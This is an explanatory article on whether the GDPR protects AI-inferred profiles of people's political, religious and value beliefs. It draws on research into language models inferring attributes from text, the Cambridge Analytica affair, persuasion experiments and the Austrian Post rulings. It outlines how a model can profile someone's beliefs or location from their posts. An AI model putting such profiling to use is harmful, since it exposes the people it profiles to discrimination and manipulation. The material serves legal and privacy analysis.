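# Legal protection for AI-inferred profiles of a person's beliefs and values

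## What an inferred profile of beliefs is and which law applies to it

An inferred profile is a record about a person that software has worked out from other data, such as messages, purchases or browsing history. A value profile is an inferred profile of what the person believes, cares about or prioritizes. Advertisers, political campaigns, employers and insurers have taken an interest in such profiles. Chatbots have made them easier to produce, because people tell chatbots a great deal and a language model can read all of it. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and protects political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs more strictly than most other information. Courts and regulators have only partly settled whether a machine's guess about those beliefs gets the same protection as a person's own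 statement of them.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of 20 people who texted a chatbot over a month, gives an example of such a guess. One participant had voiced irritation about a "political brother" and had written of being "so bored" at a "boring job" on a recent election day. The researchers later had a language model write chat messages in that person's place. The model first wrote out its reasoning, which concluded that the person had not voted, although none of the remarks it cited mentions voting.

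The model also used the same logs of small talk, which averaged about 159 exchanges per person, to predict how each participant would answer a standard 57-item psychological questionnaire. The questionnaire scores how much each of 19 values matters to a person, including self-direction (roughly, thinking and choosing for oneself) and tradition. The predicted scores agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, though the model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

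### Provided, observed and inferred data

The remark about a boring job and the conclusion about voting have different origins, and much of the legal argument depends on that difference. Provided data are what a person gives a system, such as a user's typed statement "I am a Quaker". Observed data are what the system records of her behaviour, such as time stamps showing that she never opens the app on Sunday mornings. Inferred data are conclusions drawn about her, such as a note in her file that reads "probably religious, values community". She did not write that note and may never see it.

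Commercial chatbots readily produce notes of this last kind. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. Each asked GPT-5.2 to list, under 18 headings, the facts they had stated about themselves and what it inferred about them. Under "values and worldview", the slower, more deliberate version of the model reported no stated fact for 5 of the 15, but offered an inference for every one of them. It inferred more basic details less often, offering no guess at gender for 6 people and none at place of origin for 7.

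The participants rated 72% of the inferences at 5 or 6 on a six-point scale of correctness. That figure warrants some caution because the sample is tiny and people easily accept vague, agreeable descriptions of their own values. Participants gave a 5 or 6 to only 76% of the "facts", the items that the model presented as their own statements. A system's "stated by the user" label is therefore an unreliable guide to what the user provided, which is a problem for any law that treats stated and inferred data differently.

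### How a language model infers attributes from text

A language model learns to predict words from an enormous body of text. People who share a region, a religion or a party also tend to share vocabulary and tastes, and the model learns these correlations from the text. To build a profile, someone only has to paste a person's posts or messages into a prompt with a fixed instruction, such as to name the writer's age and home town. The model responds with the details that best fit the clues, and it can give its reasons. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a comment about waiting for "a hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. The comment named no city, and nobody had trained the model specially for the task.

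*Value Faces* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for inferring values. It uses ten basic values from the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose work also underlies the 19-value questionnaire. The program sends each conversation to a language model separately. For each value, the model writes one sentence on how the person expresses it and gives a rating from 1 (the person shows the opposite) to 5 (the person shows it strongly). The model must enter "no data" if the conversation holds no evidence either way. It also scores, from 0 to 100, how useful the conversation is for judging values. The program gives conversations with higher scores more weight when it merges the ratings into one profile.

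Staab and colleagues made an early, broad measurement of how accurately a language model can infer personal attributes from text. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, none of which is a belief: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. After an anonymisation tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The overall scores are inflated because the comments came from forums likely to contain personal details, and because the test counted only labels of which the human readers were at least "quite certain".

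Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested something much closer to an inferred profile. They collected arguments by 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and comments by nearly 2,000 Reddit users whose side was clear from their standing in a partisan forum. A model guessed the author's party from each text and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. A program then took a majority vote among the model's most confident guesses about each user. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Random guessing would score 0.5 in this test, and a perfect result would score 1.

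When GPT-4o guessed a person's party from a single text, it scored only 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. Pooling its guesses raised the scores to 0.685 and 0.799, even with political discussions left out. Debate.org arguments about religion were almost as predictive of party as arguments about politics (0.742 against 0.750), while sports, music and fashion were less predictive. Some of the words that indicated party were names, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

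GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models infer more from the same material. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 read logs of other chatbots' conversations with users. In every setting, both recovered more personal attributes than those chatbots had. A chat log that reveals little today may reveal much more to someone who obtains it in a few years.

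All of these methods end in written output. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot also forms an unwritten profile of its user in its internal activity during a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from one Llama model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the users' messages predict the same attributes with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98, without a language model. The probes may therefore have detected only the users' wording. For similar probes on another set of conversations, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports F1 scores mostly below 0.3. It is therefore unproven that chatbots form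 hidden profiles, but a written profile is enough to raise the legal problem.

### Why a label is only a probability

Lee and colleagues tested groups made up only of Republicans and Democrats, in about equal numbers. Most beliefs that a company or a state might look for are less common than that. When a belief is rarer, a larger share of the people identified as holding it are misidentified, even if the method is equally good at distinguishing those who hold it from those who don't.

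Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 hold a certain belief. A classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags 170 people, of whom 80 hold the belief and 90 do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the belief | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not hold it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 people with a label, 90 do not hold the belief, so 53% of the labels are wrong. The classifier is still informative, because a label raises the probability that someone holds the belief from 10% to 47%. The list is useful to a campaign choosing where to send leaflets, but it includes false entries about the religion or politics of 90 people. If 500 of the 1,000 people held the belief, the same classifier would label 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, and only 11% of its labels would be false. An accuracy figure therefore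 means little for any one person unless we know how common the belief is in the group.

Errors in inferred values are hard to count because readers disagree about which values a comment expresses. A person's party membership, by contrast, can be looked up. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises earlier attempts to detect values in text for assuming that every text has one correct label. One of these attempts was a model that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users.

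### What the GDPR covers

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The definition does not require the information to be true or to come from the person, so on its wording it covers a guess about a known user. The same article defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict aspects such as performance at work, health, interests or behaviour. Beliefs are not among the examples, but "in particular" leaves the list open, so drawing up a value profile counts as profiling. The legal duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

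Profiling is lawful if the controller has one of the ordinary legal grounds. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, sets stricter rules. Its first paragraph prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, or racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call all of these special category data.

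The second paragraph lifts the prohibition in ten situations, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* sets out in brief. A private company that builds profiles will look mainly to two of them:

- the person has given explicit consent, for one or more specified purposes;
- the person has manifestly made the data public.

Not-for-profit bodies such as parties, churches and unions have an exception for some of their own activities. The other seven exceptions cover obligations under employment and social security law, vital interests, legal claims, substantial public interest, health or social care, public health, and research, statistics or public archives.

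The exception for public data is harder to apply to inferences. Someone who posts about Taylor Swift has made the posts public, but someone else produced the party label that a model derives from them. The list also leaves out the need to perform a contract and the company's own "legitimate interests", two grounds on which companies often rely for ordinary personal data. A company may therefore be able to keep a value profile without consent if the profile falls outside Article 9, but it will usually need explicit consent if the profile falls inside.

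In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft would have changed the treatment of special category data, but *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the final proposal left the definition alone. The Commission did propose narrowing the definition of personal data. Member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, but accepted new provisions for sensitive data in the training of AI models, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. As a note of the Council of the EU describes it, the Commission's proposed exception for AI would cover only a controller that does not aim to process special category data but ends up with some anyway, so a company that sets out to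 profile beliefs could not use it. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position when White wrote, and the existing text remains the law until the institutions agree on a new one.

### Two questions about Article 9

Whether a guess counts as data about beliefs depends on the meaning of "revealing". One can argue that a probability reveals nothing, especially about the 90 people in the example whose label is false. If every clue counted, a music playlist would become special category data as soon as a model could infer a party preference from it. The opposing argument is that a person whom an employer or an official treats as a believer suffers the consequences whether or not the label is true, and a rule that protected only correct guesses would give wrongly labelled people less protection than others. The EU Court of Justice has had to decide how broadly to read the word when data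 indicate a protected trait only indirectly.

A second question is whether values count as beliefs. Yun and colleagues separate values (what a person considers important) from beliefs (what a person views as true) and preferences (what a person chooses over something else). Article 9 lists opinions and beliefs but not values, and a high score for tradition is not a creed. In ordinary life, however, the categories overlap. Pacifism, for example, is a view about both what is true and what matters most. A value score may also come under Article 9 indirectly, if it allows a reader to work out the person's religion or party, and the answer then depends on the first question again. The conclusion that a bored participant had not voted is a hard case on both questions, because it is a guess and because it concerns conduct, from which a reader may or may not infer a political opinion.

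## Cambridge Analytica and targeting by personality

Cambridge Analytica was the trading name of a group of British and American companies that sold voter profiling to political campaigns. In 2014 and 2015 it bought personality scores for about 30 million Americans, nearly all of whom had never taken the test behind the scores. It wanted the scores for psychographic targeting, which means choosing messages for people based on their inferred personality, attitudes or values. The company collapsed in 2018, and regulators imposed penalties of more than $5 billion on Facebook, where the data came from. The profiles were guesses, many of them about politics, but almost every penalty concerned how Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data behind them.

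### Predicting traits from likes

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or OCEAN for short. Academics at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre ran a Facebook quiz, myPersonality, that scored people on these traits. They then compared each person's scores with their "likes", which users click to endorse pages on subjects such as films, bands and politicians.

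In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personal attributes from the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. They condensed the likes into 100 summary dimensions and fitted a statistical model that predicted each attribute from those dimensions. When tested on people left out of the fitting, the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy and Christians from Muslims with 82%.

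The 85% means that, given one Democrat and one Republican chosen at random, the model can tell which is which 85% of the time. It is not the share of people the model labels correctly, which also depends on how common a belief is. The model predicted personality less well. Its predictions correlated with people's quiz scores at 0.43 for openness and at about 0.3 for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, where 1 would be a perfect match. On these figures, a campaign would have learned more about its voters from their predicted party than from their predicted personality.

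Cambridge Analytica was interested in both. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the 2019 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decision against it, gives an example of the kind of link the company hoped to exploit. Someone who liked pages about George W. Bush, hip-hop and the romantic comedy *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* was more likely to have a conventional, conservative personality. The researchers also claimed that their algorithm might be able to judge someone's personality better than colleagues, family or even a spouse could.

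### From a paid quiz to 30 million profiles

In its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), traced how Cambridge Analytica got its data. The ICO reported that the company first approached David Stillwell, whose myPersonality quiz had already gathered a large Facebook dataset for research. Stillwell refused, citing data protection. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Stillwell's university, offered to do the work instead.

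Kogan could still collect data about Facebook users' friends, which Cambridge Analytica could no longer do itself. Facebook had long allowed apps to collect this data along with the user's own. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this access, but gave existing apps, including Kogan's, a year to adjust. Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, SCL Elections, in June 2014. He then turned his old app into the one that became known as "thisisyourdigitallife".

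A survey firm recruited Americans to take the quiz for a few dollars each. At first, half of them refused to give the app access to their Facebook accounts. The project then added a reassurance that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but the app collected each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

According to Phillips, Kogan used the quiz takers' survey answers and likes to train an algorithm to predict the answers from the likes alone. He could then run it on their friends, who had likes but had not answered a survey. He gave each score a confidence level and generally wanted at least 10 likes before he trusted it. The surveys covered personality, and successive waves also asked about political orientation, voting habits and controversial issues, so the algorithm could produce scores for those as well.

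The quiz takers provided their answers, and Facebook observed everyone's likes. The friends provided nothing, so their scores were wholly inferred. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, which reached 50 to 65 million of their friends, or very roughly 200 for each quiz taker. At least 30 million of the quiz takers and friends were identifiable US consumers. Facebook put the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

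Campaigns needed to know which voter each score described, so Kogan's company matched the Facebook records to voter files by name, date of birth and location. According to the ICO's closing letter to Parliament (2020), a matched record could hold the person's name, address and voter ID, a predicted personality, and scores for how often they voted and whether they were likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. Cambridge Analytica used its own algorithms on the records to predict partisanship and other traits, drawing on likes for pages such as "gay rights", "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". It then grouped similar people into clusters that a campaign could target with advertisements.

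### What the penalties were for

The table gives the main outcomes and their legal grounds, as Phillips and the ICO report them.

| Against whom | Outcome | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (US) | $5 billion penalty | Deceiving users about their control over their data, in violation of a 2012 order |
| Facebook (UK) | £500,000 fine | Letting apps take data unfairly, and failing to keep the data secure |
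| Cambridge Analytica (US) | Order to delete the data and everything derived from them | Deceiving quiz takers, and falsely claiming to follow a data-transfer scheme |
| Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix (US) | Settlements that required similar deletion | Their part in deceiving quiz takers |
| SCL Elections (UK) | £18,000 fine | Ignoring an order to answer an American academic's request for his own data |
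| Cambridge Analytica (UK) | A "substantial" fine, planned but never issued | Unfair processing without a legal ground, including inferences about political opinions |

The FTC charged Cambridge Analytica only with deceptive business practices, although US law also forbids "unfair" ones. The main charge rested on the company's promise to quiz takers that it would not download identifiable information. Their friends, who made up more than 99% of the people whose data the app collected, never saw the promise and so could not have relied on it. Without the promise, that charge would have had no basis, even though the profiles would have been the same. The case also produced little legal argument, because the bankrupt company never answered the complaint and the FTC took the alleged facts as established.

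The remedy was broader than the charge. The order covers the Facebook data and any information or work product derived from them, "including any algorithms or equations", so it includes the personality scores and the models that produced them. But it covers them because the data were obtained by deception, and the same order could have followed if Kogan had used the data to predict something less sensitive than personality.

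Only the ICO dealt with the inference itself. In a 2018 report, it faulted the company for not telling people that it would draw inferences about their political opinions, preferences and voting behaviour. It also reasoned that the data were "sensitive personal data" because the company used them to predict political opinions. This was the equivalent of special category data under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, which applied because the events came before the GDPR. On this reasoning, a like for a film becomes sensitive data when someone uses it to predict a person's politics. The ICO applied the act even though most or all of the people concerned were American, because a British company had processed the data in Britain.

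This was the clearest statement by a regulator in the affair that the law protects guesses about a person's politics, but it had little legal force. Cambridge Analytica had gone into administration in May 2018, and the ICO decided that a fine would only hurt the company's creditors, so it issued no penalty notice on this ground. As a result, no tribunal had to decide whether the ICO had read the act correctly.

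### What the investigators could not show

The ICO seized 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct what the company had done. In its closing letter, the ICO said SCL had probably exaggerated when it claimed to hold more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adult Americans. For most of its data science, SCL used well-known algorithms from free software libraries. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the predictions.

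The investigators suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 US presidential election. They could not determine whether any particular piece of Kogan's data had gone into any particular part of a campaign. They also concluded that his data could not have played a role in the Brexit referendum, because the data he shared with the company was about American voters.

Nobody established that the advertisements changed a vote. The seized servers could hardly have settled the matter, because their files might show who was due to see a message, but finding out how that person would have voted without it takes an experiment.

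### Experiments with personality-matched advertising

The best-known experiment came from some of the researchers who had predicted traits from likes. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers chose likes that tended to go with a high or low score on a trait and aimed the advertisements at people with those likes.

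In one campaign, women saw a beauty retailer's advertisement written for either extraverts or introverts. Those whose advertisement matched their inferred personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those whose advertisement did not. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching the message to people's openness brought 38% more clicks and 31% more installations. In a third, for a puzzle game, introverts shown an advertisement written for them produced about 30% more clicks and 20% more installations than those shown the standard one.

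These are relative increases from a very low base. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. A 50% increase on that base may justify a retailer's effort in writing two advertisements, but nearly all the women reached still bought nothing.

In their letter *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) questioned whether matching had caused the gain, because Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. They had given Facebook an audience for each advertisement, and Facebook's software had chosen who in that audience would see it, favouring people who seemed likely to respond. The extraverts who saw one advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation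 was highly unlikely to explain their results.

The reply has some merit. If Facebook's software had only learned which advertisement was better, it would have favoured that one with both audiences, and this would not make matched pairs do best. But software that found the most receptive people for each advertisement separately could have produced such a pattern, and nobody outside Facebook could inspect its choices. The experiments are suggestive evidence about cosmetics and phone games, and weaker evidence about votes, which people have more reason to think over. They do not show how good Cambridge Analytica's scores were.

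### Language models with and without personal data

Language models have revived the question because they can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost. They also make it easier to test, because a researcher can randomly decide whether the model receives information about the reader, without relying on an advertising platform.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports a widely cited experiment that seems to show a large effect. In it, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received sociodemographic information about the participant. In the debates where AI and humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with that information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards rose by 81.2%, with a wide margin of error (26% to 161%).

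*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites that result as evidence of a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive, and describes the 81.2% as a gain over a persuader without personal data. The gain is actually over human debaters, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. An earlier working paper on the project, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-4 without personal data had a smaller and statistically non-significant advantage over humans. This suggests that the data helped but does not prove it, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may still be due to chance.

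A much larger experiment measured the contribution of personal data directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

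- They told the model the person's initial attitude and the reasons the person had given for it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with such information, plus details such as age, gender and party.
- They had a second model, which knew all of this, choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised that to 10.60. The instruction to supply facts therefore added about five times as much as personalisation. One reason may be that a chatbot without a profile can still learn about its user from the conversation. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, long enough for people to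 say what bothered them and for the model to respond.

Tests of short written messages have given less consistent results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six fundraising posts for cancer charities and let them keep or donate a ten-cent bonus. The posts were either generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity, or tailored to someone with a different profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the correctly tailored posts raised no more than the generic ones, while the wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused the machine-written posts, so the better result for tailoring must be at least partly due to the new human writers,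 the new participants or chance.

Other researchers have found clearer benefits from tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than untailored ones. The paper's own experiment compared ads tailored by a language model with ads tailored by a human expert. Participants with a matching personality chose the model's ad 51.1% of the time and the expert's 48.9%. This shows that a language model can tailor ads as well as a person can, but the experiment included no generic ad, so it can't show whether tailoring makes ads more effective.

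Personal data probably make a message somewhat more persuasive on average, but usually by much less than Cambridge Analytica implied in its sales pitches. The largest experiment used models that were current in May 2025, and later ones may make better use of a profile, which could increase the effect. However, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Caffier and colleagues used what participants had said about themselves. A campaign that infers profiles will get some wrong, which could reduce the effect. The first fundraising experiment suggests that a message written for the wrong person can do worse than a generic one.

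### Should protection depend on proof that targeting works?

Some data protection rules depend on the effects of targeting. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. The UK regulator, the ICO, accepts in its guidance *Profiling in political campaigning* that much political targeting is probably automated in this sense. But it thinks Article 22 will seldom apply, because many things influence a vote and it is very hard to show that a message caused it. Even a change of mind about how to vote would probably not be significant enough.

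The same guidance treats fairness differently. In its example, a campaign group scores people for neuroticism about crime and sends the most anxious ones frightening messages about knives. The ICO considers this likely to be unfair because people would not expect their data to be used this way and would find it intrusive. This assessment does not depend on whether the messages frightened anyone or won any votes.

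In the regulator's view, the strictest protection does not depend on accuracy either. According to the ICO's *Special category data*, a campaigner who sets out to infer political opinions must comply with Article 9 however confident they are in the guess. Cambridge Analytica's party scores would fall under that rule even if they were inaccurate. Its personality scores are a harder case because Article 9 mentions neither personality nor values. They might count only if the company used them to infer someone's politics.

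There is still a good argument for considering the effects of personality targeting. Campaigns have a legitimate interest in reaching voters, and the ICO itself accepts targeting that is fair, transparent and lawful. A government that wants to prohibit a kind of political message because it manipulates people should have evidence that it does, and the evidence for personality targeting is thin. This argument applies to restrictions on advertising, such as the EU's limits on targeted political advertisements, but much less to rules on who may compile records of other people's political views.

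Such a file can do harm even if no advertisement works. The ICO found that data apparently from Kogan's project was held in private Gmail accounts and on various servers, with little thought given to security. Kogan had shared some of the data, or the scores modelled from them, with two universities and another company. An employer or a hostile neighbour who obtained a list of likely supporters of "gay rights" could misuse it without persuading anyone. A rule that required proof of persuasion would give the least protection to people who were labelled wrongly, because they are the least likely to be persuaded by messages chosen to fit their labels.

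## Austrian Post and its guesses at party preference

Austrian courts had to decide whether a guess about someone's politics is data about political opinions, a question no court had to decide in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The dispute concerned Austrian Post, the national postal company, which also traded in addresses for advertisers. In January 2019 the journalism platform Addendum reported that the company had recorded the presumed political leanings of about 3 million customers, according to OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Developments In Austrian Case Law* (2021). The figure in the final judgment is about 2.2 million, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. That is roughly a quarter of Austria's population, and the company had not asked for their consent.

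The dispute went through two sets of courts. In the administrative courts, the company challenged the data protection authority's order to stop and its fine. The Federal Administrative Court heard those cases first, and the Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) made the final rulings. Meanwhile, people the company had labelled sued it in the civil courts, which have a separate Supreme Court.

### From anonymous polls to named voters

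VwGH (2021), the court's December 2021 ruling on the order to stop, describes how the company had worked since 2017. Polling institutes asked anonymous respondents about their interest in election advertising from the various parties and about their age, education, income and place of residence. The company used these characteristics to define marketing groups. For each group, it combined the poll answers with regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to be interested in each party's advertising. It then assigned each person in its address database to a group and copied the group's probabilities into that person's record.

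A record held the person's title, name, address and date of birth, and could hold a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each of five parties. The company sold the ratings to political parties, which, according to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, wanted to avoid sending material to people who would not want it.

Austrian Post needed to know only which group someone belonged to, whereas Cambridge Analytica had worked from each person's own likes. Two neighbours of the same age, education and income could therefore get the same ratings from Austrian Post, whatever their views. If 60% of a group of 1,000 people would welcome a party's leaflets, and the company treats this as "high", all 1,000 get that label, including the 400 who don't want them.

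### Whether a group average is information about a person

The company's main defence was that the ratings were not personal data, which would mean the GDPR did not apply to them. It argued that the ratings described an anonymous marketing group and were only a conjecture about any individual member. Rainer Knyrim had defended much the same view in an Austrian law journal in 2019, arguing that the figures were abstract averages that the company merely "ascribed" to people.

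The company added that if the ratings were ruled to be personal data, publishing election results would be unlawful. It reasoned that a district's results would also be personal data, because anyone who knows how the district voted and who lives there can work out how likely each resident is to favor a given party.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in a judgment of 15 April 2021, which the VwGH quotes at length and follows. The defence has some force, because a buyer gets the same information from the rating about every member of the group. But the Supreme Court held that the test is whether someone makes a statement about a group or marks an individual as a member of it. A table of average incomes by street is a statement about groups, but a company that assigns a named resident to a spending class because of her street has recorded something about her.

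The comparison with election results fails for the same reason. Published results do not link named voters to parties, so a reader who wants a probability for one resident has to make that link himself. Austrian Post had made it for its customers, and its business depended on doing so, because a political party can get group averages from a pollster but needs names and addresses to send leaflets.

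The Federal Administrative Court had reached the same result in November 2020 with a three-part test. The content of a rating concerned a specific person, even if it gave only a likely inclination. Its purpose was to treat people differently by sending leaflets only to some of them. It also had an impact on them, because they received different mail.

The VwGH also held that a rating does not have to be correct to be personal data. It gave the example of the statement "X is a reliable employee", which is information about X even if X is unreliable. It also relied on *Nowak*, a 2017 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can be personal data. Austrian Post cited another EU ruling, under which the legal analysis in a residence permit file is not itself personal data. The VwGH did not consider the cases comparable, because a party rating is a conclusion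 about a person's inclinations, not legal reasoning.

Austrian Post guessed people's party preferences without using anything they had written, bought or read, so the link between each person and the guess was close to the weakest possible. A profile that a language model infers from someone's own messages is more clearly about that person, so it would be harder to argue that it only describes a group average.

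### Why a guess that may be wrong still counted

The company's second defence concerned Article 9. The English text prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions, while the German text refers to data from which such opinions *hervorgehen*, or emerge. Knyrim argued that an opinion can emerge only from something that comes from the person. The company pointed out that it had neither collected the ratings from the people concerned nor derived them from their behaviour. It warned that the authority's reading would extend Article 9 further than the legislator had wanted.

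The Supreme Court relied on the purpose of Article 9, which gives extra protection to certain kinds of data because they carry a high risk of harm and discrimination. A presumed opinion can expose someone to the same risk, so the court held that the article covers presumed political preferences as well as actual ones. The argument about the verb then had little force, because the ratings in a person's record showed quite clearly which opinion the company attributed to that person.

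This is a generous reading of the text, which mentions political opinions but not suspected ones. The narrower reading would have been very hard to apply. To find out which of the 2.2 million records fell under Article 9, the authority would have had to collect people's real political opinions by asking how they vote, then compare their answers with the ratings.

The company also objected that only some combinations of high and low ratings revealed a political preference, so the legal status of the data would vary from record to record. The VwGH replied that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is a political attitude too and can also lead to worse treatment. A record with five "low" ratings therefore gets the same protection as one with a "very high", and the controller does not have to separate sensitive records from harmless ones.

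Finally, the company described the ratings as an ordinary marketing classification whose only consequence was that some people would miss certain advertisements. The court noted that others became preselected targets for political parties. A buyer can use the same label to send someone leaflets or to put that person at a disadvantage.

The Supreme Court accepted that data do not fall under Article 9 merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics. The claim concerned the finished ratings, not the address, sex and other details used to produce them. The court left open whether such harmless details become special category data when a company uses them to guess at politics. The British regulator had said that Facebook likes do when used this way. The VwGH added that an indirect indication can be enough for Article 9 to apply if an average, objective outsider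 would recognise it. The EU court has since laid down a general test on this point.

Both Austrian courts decided the point without referring it to the EU court. The VwGH thought the answer left no room for reasonable doubt, even though Knyrim had published the opposite view. Without a ruling from the EU court, the decisions bind nobody outside Austria, but courts elsewhere in the EU apply the same article and can adopt the reasoning.

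### The order to stop and delete

Because the ratings fell under Article 9, the company needed an exception to its prohibition. It had no consent, so it relied on an Austrian trade law that lets address traders use "marketing classifications". The GDPR gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected, and the company argued that the ratings must be marketing classifications because nobody can correct a probability calculation. National law can permit the use of special category data, but only for reasons of substantial public interest. According to BDK Advokati, the Federal Administrative Court held that the economic interests of marketing companies do not qualify.

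In February 2019, the authority had ordered the company to stop processing the ratings immediately and to delete them within two weeks. By the time the Federal Administrative Court ruled, the company had deleted them, except for data it needed for legal disputes, so the court lifted the deletion order. It kept the ban on using party affinities for address trading and direct marketing without consent. The company argued that the ban should also be lifted because the data were gone. The VwGH disagreed, because deleting the results of past processing does not prevent the company from calculating them again, as the ban does. The company could quickly produce new ratings from the polls and the address database.

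### From €18 million to €13 million

The fine took much longer to settle than the ban. In October 2019 the authority fined Austrian Post €18 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then. Post and Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data* reported that the decision also covered direct marketing that used data on how often people received parcels and moved house.

On 26 November 2020, the same day that it upheld the ban, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the fine on procedural grounds and discontinued the penalty proceedings. It had no doubt that the processing was unlawful, but it found that the authority had not identified an individual whose culpable conduct could be attributed to the company, as Austrian rules on administrative penalties required. OBLIN Attorneys at Law describe this as a formal error.

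The authority appealed. According to the law firm CMS, the VwGH paused the case until the EU court ruled on a similar dispute over a fine on the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. In December 2023 the EU court held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the violation to a particular person, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. The VwGH then set aside the discontinuation and sent the case back.

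In December 2024 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the main violations but reduced the fine to €16 million because of mitigating circumstances that arose during the long proceedings. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* explains that the court also faulted the company's risk assessment, which had concluded that the processing posed no high risk to people's rights. The company went to the Constitutional Court, which in December 2025 declined to hear the case, and to the VwGH. On 24 June 2026 the VwGH set the fine at €13 million, plus €100,000 towards the costs of the proceedings.

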